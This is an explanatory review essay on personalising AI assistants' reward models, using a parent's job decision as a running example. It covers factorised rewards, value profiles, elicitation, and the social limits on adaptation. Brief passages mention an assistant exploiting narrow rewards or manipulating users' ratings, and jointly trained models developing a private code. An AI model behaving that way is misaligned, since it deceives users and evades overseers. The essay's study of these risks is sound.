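- A caring parent has weights of (1.5, 0.5). The difference in reward is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so this parent picks the care reply with probability σ(1), or 73 per cent.
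- An ambitious parent has weights of (0.5, 1.5). The difference is −1, and the probability is 27 per cent.

If a new parent picks the care reply, the probability that this is a caring parent becomes 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 73 per cent, since the two types were equally likely beforehand. Each further choice of a care reply multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the probability is 88 per cent after two choices in total and 95 per cent after three.

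Three choices of the care reply in a row would be lucky, though, because a caring parent picks the ambition reply about a quarter of the time, and each such pick cancels one pick of the care reply. Reaching 95 per cent would take six or seven comparisons on average. That is still very few, which is the great attraction of the method. Once the base rewards exist, learning about a new person means estimating a few weights, an ordinary statistical problem with a single best answer.

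The example assumes that someone has already defined "appeal to care" and "appeal to ambition". Shenfeld and colleagues instead learn the base rewards from many people's choices, much as a film service might infer the dimensions along which its viewers' tastes differ. These choices don't determine a unique set of dimensions. Doubling every score for care and halving everyone's weight on it would predict exactly the same choices, as would blending care and ambition into two new mixtures and adjusting the weights to match. When the researchers had GPT-4 label the learned dimensions, it gave contrasts such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which closely resembled the traits they had given their simulated users. It is unclear whether ordinary chat ratings would yield a dimension for family versus career.

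A small test with 28 volunteers gave encouraging results. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 were between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's default reply. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). But the study didn't compare these replies with ones fitted to a different volunteer, so some of the improvement might come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

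In another comparison, on PRISM, replies based on the instructions that participants had written for an AI beat unpersonalised replies 61.9 per cent of the time. Replies personalised by factorisation did so 76.7 per cent of the time after five ratings and 80.2 per cent after ten. This seems to support the claim that people's choices reveal more about them than they can say themselves, but language models did the rating and judging in place of the participants.

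### When the caring reply is also the longer one

Real replies differ in more than their appeal to care and ambition. Suppose the care reply is also longer, perhaps because it discusses the children's ages and the school run. With a third base reward for length, the care reply's base rewards differ from the other reply's by (+1, −1, +1) for care, ambition and length. For an ambitious parent who likes long replies, with weights of (0.5, 1.5, 2), the difference in reward is 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1, the same as for a caring parent who is indifferent to length.

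| Parent | Weights (care, ambition, length) | Picks a long care reply over a short ambition reply | Picks a short care reply over a long ambition reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, indifferent to length | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Ambitious, likes long replies | (0.5, 1.5, 2) | 73% | 5% |

If the reply that favours care is always the longer one, no number of choices will distinguish parents who value care from ambitious parents who like detail. The assistant could then tell an ambitious parent to stay at home because that parent prefers detailed replies.

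*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people's judgements of replies are systematically confounded with length, and that longer replies are over-represented among the ones people choose. Removing length from the reward can do harm, because people sometimes want the longer reply. The paper cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length mattered.

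Reward models also tend to favour style over values when they have information about both. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave six models a description of a user's values and preferred style, then offered one reply that fitted the values and one that fitted the style. The models favoured the style by 32.83 per cent. The descriptions contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, so a shortage of information about values can't explain the result.

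The last column of the table suggests that changing the question works better. If the assistant offers a short care reply and a long ambition reply, and the parent picks the care reply, the probability that this is the caring parent rises from 50 to 94 per cent. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about users with biases: a biased and an unbiased user can make identical choices in different settings, so an assistant can tell them apart by deliberately intervening but not by passively observing.

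Shenfeld and colleagues built something similar into their system. After each answer, it finds the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain given the person's answers so far, and generates a pair of replies to match. With this method, 15 questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 randomly chosen ones. But it only works for qualities that the base rewards already distinguish. If the training data never separated care from length, the system has no basis for asking about them separately.

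### How far a few ratings go

Several 2026 papers tested whether a handful of ratings is enough for a new user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, kept the weighted sum of base rewards and looked for better starting weights. Their method, *meta reward modelling*, treats each person in the training data as a new user. It adjusts the weights using a small part of that person's comparisons and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the base rewards so that the next adjustment works better. People whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this last step.

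*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines factorisation with a range of plausible users. The range is wide for someone who has rated only three replies, or whose choices suggest several different preferences. Training gives less weight to comparisons with an uncertain reward.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, began by testing a simpler approach, in which a person's past choices are pasted into the prompt and the reward model has to infer what they have in common. They reversed the labels, so that every reply the person had chosen appeared as rejected. The reversed record describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct didn't change. The models did use the pasted text, since it greatly improved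 their accuracy on the training data, but they seem to have relied on cues such as the topics the person had asked about.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, *test-time training*, changes some of the model's own weights, W, just before it scores a reply for this person. Each past comparison makes one change:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction linked to high reward, and η sets the size of the change. New replies then score higher if they resemble those the person chose and lower if they resemble those the person rejected. Reversing every label reverses the change exactly, and 78 per cent of the correct predictions changed when the labels were reversed.

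The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two replies a user would choose:

| Method | Users | Pooled model | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM participants | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | People rating summaries of Reddit posts | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM participants | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | People rating summaries of Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.4% |
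| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, very diverse | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Constructed, two types | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Constructed, four types | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% |

Figures are comparable only within a row. The two rows of simulated users use the same benchmark in different set-ups, and the pooled model scored 90.5 per cent in one and 48.8 per cent in the other.

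The large gains all came from tests on users whom researchers invented. With real people, the best methods gained between 0.7 and 2 percentage points, or 7 to 20 more correct predictions in every thousand. Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher scores, 65.2 and 69.6 per cent, but those runs started from a newer general reward model, so personalisation may not account for all of the increase.

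Test-time training looks like progress on the constructed users. In Wang and colleagues' own runs with two types of user, it reached 75.4 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for meta reward modelling. But they used models of only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and no real users, and a much larger model might make better use of choices pasted into its prompt.

Older methods often did worse than no personalisation. In tests by Cai and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the 2024 hidden-variable method scored slightly below the pooled model on new PRISM users. Shenfeld and colleagues' version of factorisation predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for simulated users it had trained on, but only 81.1 per cent for new ones, compared with the pooled model's 90.5 per cent. The base rewards had probably adapted too closely to the people in the training data.

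Averages could also hide people whom these methods serve badly. For the tenth of new PRISM users who were hardest to predict, Cai and colleagues' method was right only 38 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. That low score may be mostly due to chance, because each person was tested on few comparisons. A typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and Cai and colleagues kept half of each person's data for testing. If the method predicted everybody's choices with 65 per cent accuracy, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37 per cent on ten comparisons each. The figure therefore leaves open whether people with unusual tastes fare badly.

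Lee and colleagues' method also cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on PRISM from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. With more reliable confidence estimates, an assistant could ask a question or give a balanced answer when it is unsure about a parent, which seems at least as useful as one more correct guess in a hundred.

None of these results tests the claim that feedback corrects itself with use. Cai and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay the same, and say that existing datasets capture them at only one point in time. They also measured predictions, not the replies an assistant would write. They warn that a reward learned from narrow feedback is easy to exploit, so an assistant could find replies that score well without serving the person, and might even learn to manipulate the ratings.

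### Replies too alike to reveal a difference

The small gains on PRISM could mean that people's preferences differ less than supporters of personalisation think. Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the replies people compared were too similar to reveal the differences in their preferences.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using 60 everyday prompts and replies written to reflect different values. The two most important contrasts were between traditional and secular values, and between an emphasis on economic and physical security and one on self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies. The models' range matched only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. Someone who writes that they are struggling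 with a loss might want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't show that preference by choosing among replies that are all secular.

To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and replies and had GPT-4o relabel them, always choosing the reply closer to a given value, such as tradition. This imitates raters who hold the value and apply it far more consistently than people would. Yet assistants fine-tuned on these labels expressed the value barely more than before, and won against the original model at a rate close to chance. PRISM's replies came from 21 models, so using many models did not solve the problem.

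To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". At least one of the four was traditional 60 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent with the usual method of generating each reply independently. Fine-tuning on these sets raised the win rates to about 70 to 90 per cent. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. But it judged both kinds of replies, and its errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

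The worked example shows why variety in the replies matters. Suppose both replies to the parent recommend asking for flexible hours, but one mentions the children slightly more, so that the difference in φ is (+0.1, −0.1) instead of (+1, −1). A caring parent would now pick the care reply only 52 or 53 times in 100. Each choice would carry little information, and most choices would cancel out. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 comparisons on average instead of six or seven, so a difference one-tenth as large makes learning about a hundred times slower.

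Zhang and colleagues used their technique to collect *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The typical participant made 67 comparisons. Participants explained their choices in writing for 44 per cent of all comparisons, which could help researchers tell whether people liked the advice or its length. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to supplement it with simulated ratings. *Community Alignment* would let researchers test factorisation on real disagreements about the same replies.

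It is less clear how an ordinary assistant could collect such data. Participants in *Community Alignment* earned at least $28 an hour to read four contrasting replies at a time. A parent who must answer a job offer by Friday may want one good reply, but would have to read several they disagree with before the assistant learned much about their preferences.

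## The case for turning choices and answers into a readable profile

A parent who has compared dozens of replies still can't see what the assistant has learned from those choices. If the system wrongly infers that the parent puts career first, that inference is stored in a list of numbers, and the parent finds out only when the advice seems off. Questionnaire scores are labelled, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, but someone has to fill in the questionnaire. Some researchers therefore want to combine the two approaches. Their systems learn from what people choose or say and store the result as a few sentences of text. The parent could open the profile, find "prioritises career over time at home" and delete it.

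Text is also portable between models. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that an embedding means nothing outside the model that learned it, whereas any language model can use a written summary. When other models used summaries from their system, results improved by 0.76 to 8.70 per cent, depending on the task and model.

A few sentences may not capture everything in a long record of choices. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information is lost.

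### From ratings to text and back

The system's encoder takes some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain those ratings. Its decoder takes the profile and a new item, and predicts how the same person rated it. The decoder never receives the original ratings, so any information it has about this particular person must come from the profile.

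The researchers used an ordinary language model with a prompt as the encoder (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the best version) and trained only the decoder, partly to keep the profiles understandable. This seems wise, because two models trained together could develop a private code in which "values tradition" means something else.

To measure what a profile contains, Sorensen and colleagues look at the decoder's prediction loss:

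loss = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. The *usable information* in a profile is the amount by which the average loss falls when the decoder receives it. Suppose the parent answers a yes-or-no survey question about whether people should turn down jobs that keep them away from home:

| What the decoder knows about the parent | Probability of the actual answer | Loss | Usable information |
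|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 bits | – |
| The parent's past ratings | 70% | 0.51 bits | 0.49 bits |
| A profile written from those ratings | 64% | 0.64 bits | 0.36 bits |

The profile keeps about 73 per cent (0.36/0.49) of the information the decoder can get from the ratings. There may not be much of that information, and the percentage does not measure how often the decoder is right. The researchers trained a separate decoder on each kind of information.

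They concentrated on four large datasets:

| Dataset | Judgements | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Answers to a US opinion survey | About 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Whether a text is hateful | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | About 4,500 | 199,000 |

In the ValuePrism dataset, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as if it were a single human rater. Success there means that the encoder can infer a principle from judgements based on it. This is useful to know, but the task is easier than describing a person who holds many values at once.

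Past ratings carried the most information on all four datasets, and the Gemini profiles kept more than 70 per cent of it. Smaller encoders did worse, and their profiles gave no significant help on DICES. Demographics added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted a great deal and demographics beat the profiles. Profiles and demographics together generally did best, so the profiles must have missed something the demographics supplied.

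The 70 per cent may owe less to individual detail than it appears to. The researchers took 100 of the profiles and searched for a small set that could serve everyone, assigning each person the profile that best predicted their ratings. With only two profiles, the decoder kept 60 per cent of the usable information on DICES and 51 per cent on OpinionQA. On DICES, the two profiles described people with a high tolerance for offensive language and people who react strongly to negativity. On OpinionQA, they largely separated conservatives from liberals. On both datasets, eight profiles did roughly as well as giving each person their own. Small sets kept less of the information on the other two datasets, where people (or principles) may differ in more ways.

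A readable profile is useful only if its wording affects predictions in the way a reader would expect. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini to match two profiles with two sets of predictions. For the morality of refusing a vaccine, for example, a profile that stressed individual liberty led the decoder to predict "moral" with 92 per cent probability, and one that stressed the collective good led it to predict "immoral" with 94 per cent. Gemini matched them correctly between 80 and 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that editing the text would have roughly the effect a user expects. But the researchers picked the profiles whose predictions differed most. A parent is more likely to want a small correction, such as "career matters to me, just not as much as this", and the test doesn't show that the decoder would respond to one.

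All of these tests concern predicted ratings, not how an assistant behaves. A system could correctly predict the parent's answer to a survey question and still give poor advice about a job. PRISM was the only dataset with choices between chatbot replies, and it was one of two further datasets that were too small for reliable results.

### Asking people questions

If the parent has never rated a reply about work and family, no encoder can find that priority in the ratings, but an assistant could ask about it. This is called *elicitation*, and language models made a flexible form of it possible because they can write each question based on the previous answer.

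In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called their version generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes, then predicted their answers to new questions on the same subject. Each of the 388 participants was assigned one method and one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead.

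In six of ten comparisons, asking people questions predicted their answers better than having them describe their preferences in a paragraph. This rose to seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, though on the bread question the groups were too small to rule out chance. People generally found the questions no more tiring than writing. The paragraphs did poorly partly because people misdescribe their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, a parent might write "family comes first" but hesitate when asked about missing bedtime three nights a week.

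Much of the work since then has replaced people with simulations. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained one model to ask and another to answer. *TO-GATE* (2025) used conversations generated by GPT-4, and acknowledges that real elicitation could differ slightly. The difference could be much larger when the subject is values. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had also tried simulated participants, and found that they were good substitutes for people on articles and emails but not on moral reasoning, the subject closest to the promotion question.

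A few recent studies have run tests on real people. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two small ones. In the first, 21 participants judged whether a character picking apples on a grid behaved respectfully. Each participant commented on a few examples. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features the participant might be using, proposed others and prompted the participant to respond. Afterwards, it used the whole conversation to predict the participant's judgements of new cases. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car.

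| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflective questions | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Small model trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small model trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflective questions helped in both studies, though the second result is shaky because it comes from only nine people. Conversation gave better predictions than ordinary labels where people meant very different things by "respectful", but worse ones on the driving dilemmas, where they agreed more. The conversations took about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, whereas labelling 50 cases took 14 and 12. At that pace, 30 labels on the driving dilemmas would take about seven minutes, and they gave much better predictions than 18 minutes of conversation. Needing fewer examples therefore doesn't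 necessarily save the user time, though a current model would probably ask better questions than GPT-3.5, which was old even then.

Several participants also revised their idea of respect after the system's questions suggested features they hadn't considered. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had looked for a similar effect and found none. This kind of reflection may be what an undecided parent needs, but an assistant's question about bedtime might also give bedtime more weight in the answer than it would otherwise have.

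In a newer study, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 interviewed 30 people about the pictures they like, and each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A model then turned each interview into written descriptions of what might appeal to that person, and scored new photographs against them. Adding all this to an image model trained on the person's ratings cut the average error by 2.3 per cent, from 0.561 to 0.549 points. The interview presumably accounts for only part of that improvement. There may have been little room to improve, because when people rated the same photographs again later, their new ratings differed from their first ones by more than the system's error.

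People also differ in how much questioning they want. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to being asked questions varied more between users than between tasks. A fixed five-minute interview would therefore suit some parents and irritate others.

### Reward models that write out their criteria

A reward model can also produce readable text. A standard reward model returns only a number, so nobody can tell whether a reply scored well for its advice or its length. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, built one that writes its reasons before it scores. It uses a new question, some of the user's past choices and anything the user has stated outright to write a persona for that situation. It then derives weighted criteria from the persona and scores each reply against them.

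Here is how such a score might look for two replies to the parent:

| Criterion | Weight | "Ask for shorter hours" | "Take the promotion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects time with the children | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Helps the parent's career | 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Gets to the point | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted score | | 6.4 | 6.6 |

A parent who saw this could object that the children should count for more. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for the first two criteria, the scores become 6.8 and 6.2, and the other reply wins. Nobody could make that correction to an embedding. (P-GenRM produces its scores as text, so they needn't follow the weights as exactly as this.)

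The model first learns to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning then gives it one reward for scoring the user's chosen reply higher and a smaller reward for criteria that cover the user's explicit preferences, as judged by another model. A final stage focuses on difficult cases. Without the second reward, the model could pick the right reply but give irrelevant reasons for it. The second reward also improved predictions by about one percentage point.

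The tests used two sets of real users, filtered to keep people whose choices seemed to call for personalisation. The PRISM figures therefore aren't comparable with those for unfiltered PRISM users. All of these models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with one fixed persona per user | 69.8% | 62.8% |
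| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 16 attempts plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Fitting the persona to the situation seems to help, since one fixed persona did slightly worse than no personalisation on PRISM. The best results came from averaging 24 scoring schemes, 16 that the model writes for the user and 8 based on similar people. That makes sense, because errors in individual guesses partly cancel out. But averaging gives up much of the method's appeal, because the parent now has 24 sets of criteria to read, a third of them based on other people, and correcting one would hardly change the score.

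A smaller experiment supports combining what people choose with what they say. On a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 correctly predicted 62.4 per cent of choices with no information about the user. A persona it inferred from past choices alone raised this to 64.0 per cent, and the user's own written instructions alone raised it to 64.2 per cent. With both, plus the user's ratings of the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, it reached 66.2 per cent.

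### Training a model to write useful summaries

A language model that is simply asked to summarise a record of someone's choices may miss the preference behind them. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this with invented users who always chose replies about cats over replies about dogs, or the reverse. One summary described a user as preferring short, factual information and didn't mention either animal.

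To fix this, they train the summariser on how well its summaries predict the user's choices. A reward model uses the summary to predict which of two replies the user chose, and the summariser's reward rises with the probability given to the correct reply. The reward model works as in the hidden-variable method, except that z is now text. Training alternates between the summariser and the reward model, so that each adapts to the other.

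For constructed users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, learned summaries raised accuracy from 58.8 per cent with a pooled model to 69.9 per cent. A reward model given the user's true type in plain words did no better, at 69.0 per cent. Summaries from GPT-4o without training for this task gave 59.3 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from learning what to put in the summary.

Real people were harder to predict. On new conversations with PRISM users from the training data, the method reached 62.9 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent for the pooled model. It predicted poorly for users outside the training data. Nam and colleagues nevertheless gave GPT-4o summaries of 308 new users, and a reward model based on the users' survey answers scored the resulting replies above GPT-4o's default ones 72 per cent of the time. To find out whether people would agree, Kirk and colleagues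 went back to 530 PRISM participants and included a prompted model in the comparison.

GPT-4o took no part in the training but could still use the summaries, so their words presumably kept their ordinary meanings. This eases the worry about a private code, which arises because Nam and colleagues, unlike Sorensen and colleagues, trained the two models together.

### When less detail predicts better

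Sorensen and colleagues found that a profile holds less information than the ratings behind it, but Nam and colleagues found that trained summaries gave better predictions than the full record. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found the same in *RLPF*. They rewarded a summariser when another model could use its summary to pick a user's next film, book or place from four options. The summaries were 74 per cent shorter than the record of past activity and gave 12 per cent better predictions.

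These results are compatible. A summary can't contain more about a person than the record it comes from, but a model may use the summary better. Sorensen and colleagues' decoder had trained on raw ratings, and the new items came from the same dataset as the old ones. Wu and colleagues' predictor had no such training. Nam and colleagues' reward models did, but they were small and relied on the topic. When models trained on cats and dogs were tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits, the one given the raw record predicted 72.5 per cent of choices correctly, and the one given trained summaries predicted 93.7 per cent. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that reward models pick up topics from pasted choices and often ignore which reply the person preferred.

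Losing detail therefore does the most harm when the next question resembles the old ones. If a parent asks for a fourth pasta recipe, the exact record of the first three is useful, but a single accurate sentence about family would be more useful for a question about a promotion, to which the recipes are mostly irrelevant.

### Gaps and wrong guesses

But a summary can also drop details that matter. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the reward depended on the probability of the right prediction, the summaries concentrated on users' activity and took little from other sources, because subtler information barely changed the probabilities. A parent's one message about a custody hearing might predict none of their next fifty choices, yet matter more to the promotion than all of them. Liu and colleagues found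 a similar weakness in untrained summaries, which were either generic or too focused on one aspect of the person. To fix this, they had a model write a separate summary for each of several later choices, discard those that predicted the choice wrongly, and merge the rest.

Wrong guesses are probably the more serious problem. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. An ambitious parent who likes long replies can make the same choices as a caring one, and the encoder might write "puts family first" for both. A hidden variable can represent this uncertainty as a wide range of plausible values, but a plain sentence reads as settled fact. On Sorensen and colleagues' measure, if the wrong profile leads the decoder to give the parent's actual answer a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is 3.3 bits, compared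 with 1 bit if it has no information about the parent.

It helps to attach the evidence. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model infer how 20 employees of one organisation communicate, using their meeting transcripts and group chats. Each score came with quotations and a rationale, and these helped participants to spot where the model had misjudged them. It tended to overrate socially desirable traits, which is an awkward kind of error, since few people will rush to correct a profile that flatters them. Some participants also changed their ratings of themselves after seeing the evidence. They may have learned something, or merely deferred to the machine. (Whether people recognise themselves in profiles of their values is a further question, which Yun and colleagues put to their own participants.)

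A profile can also omit traits for which there is no evidence. ASPECT instead assigned a default score that implied the behaviour was absent. One of the prompts in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is more cautious. It instructs the model to list only preferences that the conversation supports, note what the user said that indicates each one, and omit anything on which the user has no strong view. For the parent, that would mean no entry on work and family until they had said something about it, and the missing entry would prompt the assistant to ask.

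Edits to the profile may not last. If the parent deletes "prioritises career over time at home" but the system keeps the ratings that produced the sentence, perhaps because they predict better than the text does, the sentence may well come back the next time the system summarises those ratings. A correction lasts only if the system also stores it as evidence and gives it more weight than the choices it contradicts.

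## The case for limiting how far an assistant adapts to one person

A profile that the parent has read, corrected and approved still describes only the parent. Suppose the parent takes the promotion and asks the assistant to write to an ex-partner, proposing that the children spend more weeknights at the ex-partner's home. The message affects the ex-partner and the children, but the parent's questionnaire and ratings don't cover what the ex-partner or the children want. An assistant that aimed only to match the parent's priorities would mention the ex-partner's night shifts only if the parent cared about them.

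The stakes are higher when an assistant acts as well as advises. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user. The parent can reconsider advice before acting on it, but an assistant with access to the parent's email could change the school pick-up arrangements before anyone has had a chance to reconsider.

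Adapting to some values can also harm other people. Power–dominance, for example, means control over others, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh counted a closer match to profiles that put it first as a success. That was reasonable for their dilemmas, in which both sides were defensible. It would be a poor standard if a manager with such a profile asked how to stop a nervous employee from complaining. A reply that matched the manager's values more closely would be worse for the employee, who has no profile in the system.

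### Echo chambers

Personalisation could also harm people even when no single reply affects them. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass that would shorten journeys and bring in trade, but destroy a wood. An assistant that knows one resident puts achievement first and another puts nature first could tell the first only about journeys and trade, and the second only about the wood. Both replies would be true, and each resident might rate theirs highly, but both would go to the public meeting without having heard the other's reasons.

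Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe polarisation of this kind in *Personalisation within bounds* as a negative externality, a harm to people other than the user. This makes it an argument for limits even if each resident is happy with their own assistant, because their consent doesn't settle whether the town is better off.

Learning from feedback could make the problem worse. If the first resident never reads a reply about the wood, the assistant can't learn from their ratings that the subject might have interested them, and it has even less reason to mention the wood next time.

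The evidence for limiting adaptation was mostly indirect when Kirk and colleagues wrote. They drew on studies of social media, where feeds favour opinions that users already hold and users come to overestimate how many people agree with them. They also cited early language models that accepted the assumptions in a user's question. A feed selects from what other people post, whereas an assistant writes its own reply and can add the opposing argument in a sentence. Kirk and colleagues also note that someone can have a particular cultural outlook and still want a balanced answer. Tests can show whether a model gives a narrower range of answers when it has information about the user, but how much common ground a town's residents share also depends on what else they read and whom they talk to.

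### Benefits, risks and three tiers

Polarisation is one of eleven risks that Kirk and colleagues list alongside eight benefits. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

| Level | Benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a result | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
| Individual | Utility: replies that suit the user's needs and values | Addiction and over-reliance; homogenisation and reinforcement of biases |
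| Individual | Autonomy: more control over how the assistant behaves | Essentialism and profiling: assumptions about who the user is |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism, including unhealthy attachment; loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion of people whom current models serve badly | Unequal access |
| Society | Diversity: no single set of values takes priority | Polarisation |
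| Society | Wider participation in shaping how models behave | Malicious use, such as fraud and manipulation |
| Society | Higher productivity | Loss of jobs |
| Society | – | Environmental costs of extra training, storage and use |

Many of the risks come from personalisation that works well. The parent is most likely to rely too much on an assistant that suits them perfectly. Other risks come from personalisation that works badly, as when a system has little data on the parent and fills the gaps with what similar people want.

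Kirk and colleagues count homogenisation among the risks of personalisation, and they distinguish three forms of it. A person can become more like their past self, because the assistant keeps repeating what they liked before. They can become more like other users, because the system draws on the preferences of people with similar tastes. And everyone can drift towards the model's own defaults, for example by writing in its style. Limits on personalisation would reduce the first two forms but not the third, and might even increase it.

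To keep the benefits within bounds, the paper proposes three tiers of control:

1. States and supranational bodies set restrictions that nobody else can change.
2. The organisation that provides the assistant can add restrictions or requirements of its own.
3. Users tailor the assistant within the space that remains.

In the parent's case, the law might forbid help with hiding income from a family court. The provider might require its assistant to mention the children's interests in any question about custody. The parent could then ask for blunt replies that put career first.

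This arrangement gives the parent real freedom while keeping some matters out of the parent's hands. But it doesn't determine what each level should restrict. A government could use the first tier to forbid advice that reflects a minority religion, and no user could undo it. The second tier gives a few companies a great deal of power, which Kirk and colleagues call worrisome. When they wrote, personalised assistants had not yet reached the public on a large scale, and they hoped that policy would arrive first. Such assistants were in wide use by 2026.

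### Users, developers and society

The message to the ex-partner could pass all three tiers and still be unfair. It breaks no law, and a provider may have no rule about it. Gabriel and colleagues offer a standard that covers such cases. They argue that an assistant has to be "appropriately responsive" to its user, its developer and society, whose claims can conflict.

An assistant could fail any of the three. If it served only the user, it might pressure the ex-partner into an arrangement that suits only the parent. If it served only the developer, it might prolong the conversation to keep the parent on the service. If it served only society, it might talk the parent out of the promotion because most people think parents should be home in the evening. The paper also asks developers to consider non-users, which would include the children.

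It is hard to decide what "appropriately" means. Gabriel and colleagues say that an assistant's principles should suit the domain it works in and should come from fair deliberation across society, which produces laws, norms and ethical standards. That gives some guidance, since family mediators and careers advisers already work under different norms. But societies disagree about how much parents owe their children, and a developer must decide what the assistant should write before they agree.

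Balancing the user's interests against other people's may matter most once everyone has an assistant. If the ex-partner's assistant also pushes for free evenings, the two assistants could argue indefinitely and leave the whole family worse off. Gabriel and colleagues warn about such coordination failures, but they also suggest that cooperative assistants might find common ground that people had missed. Two assistants that each gave some weight to the other household might discover that the ex-partner is free on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

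### How two companies draw the line

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a public document it reorganised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI's instructions take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users'. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

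A user's values can therefore influence a great deal, but it matters how the model learned about them. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes similar rules for memories and past conversations. The model should distinguish what users have said from what it has concluded about them, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

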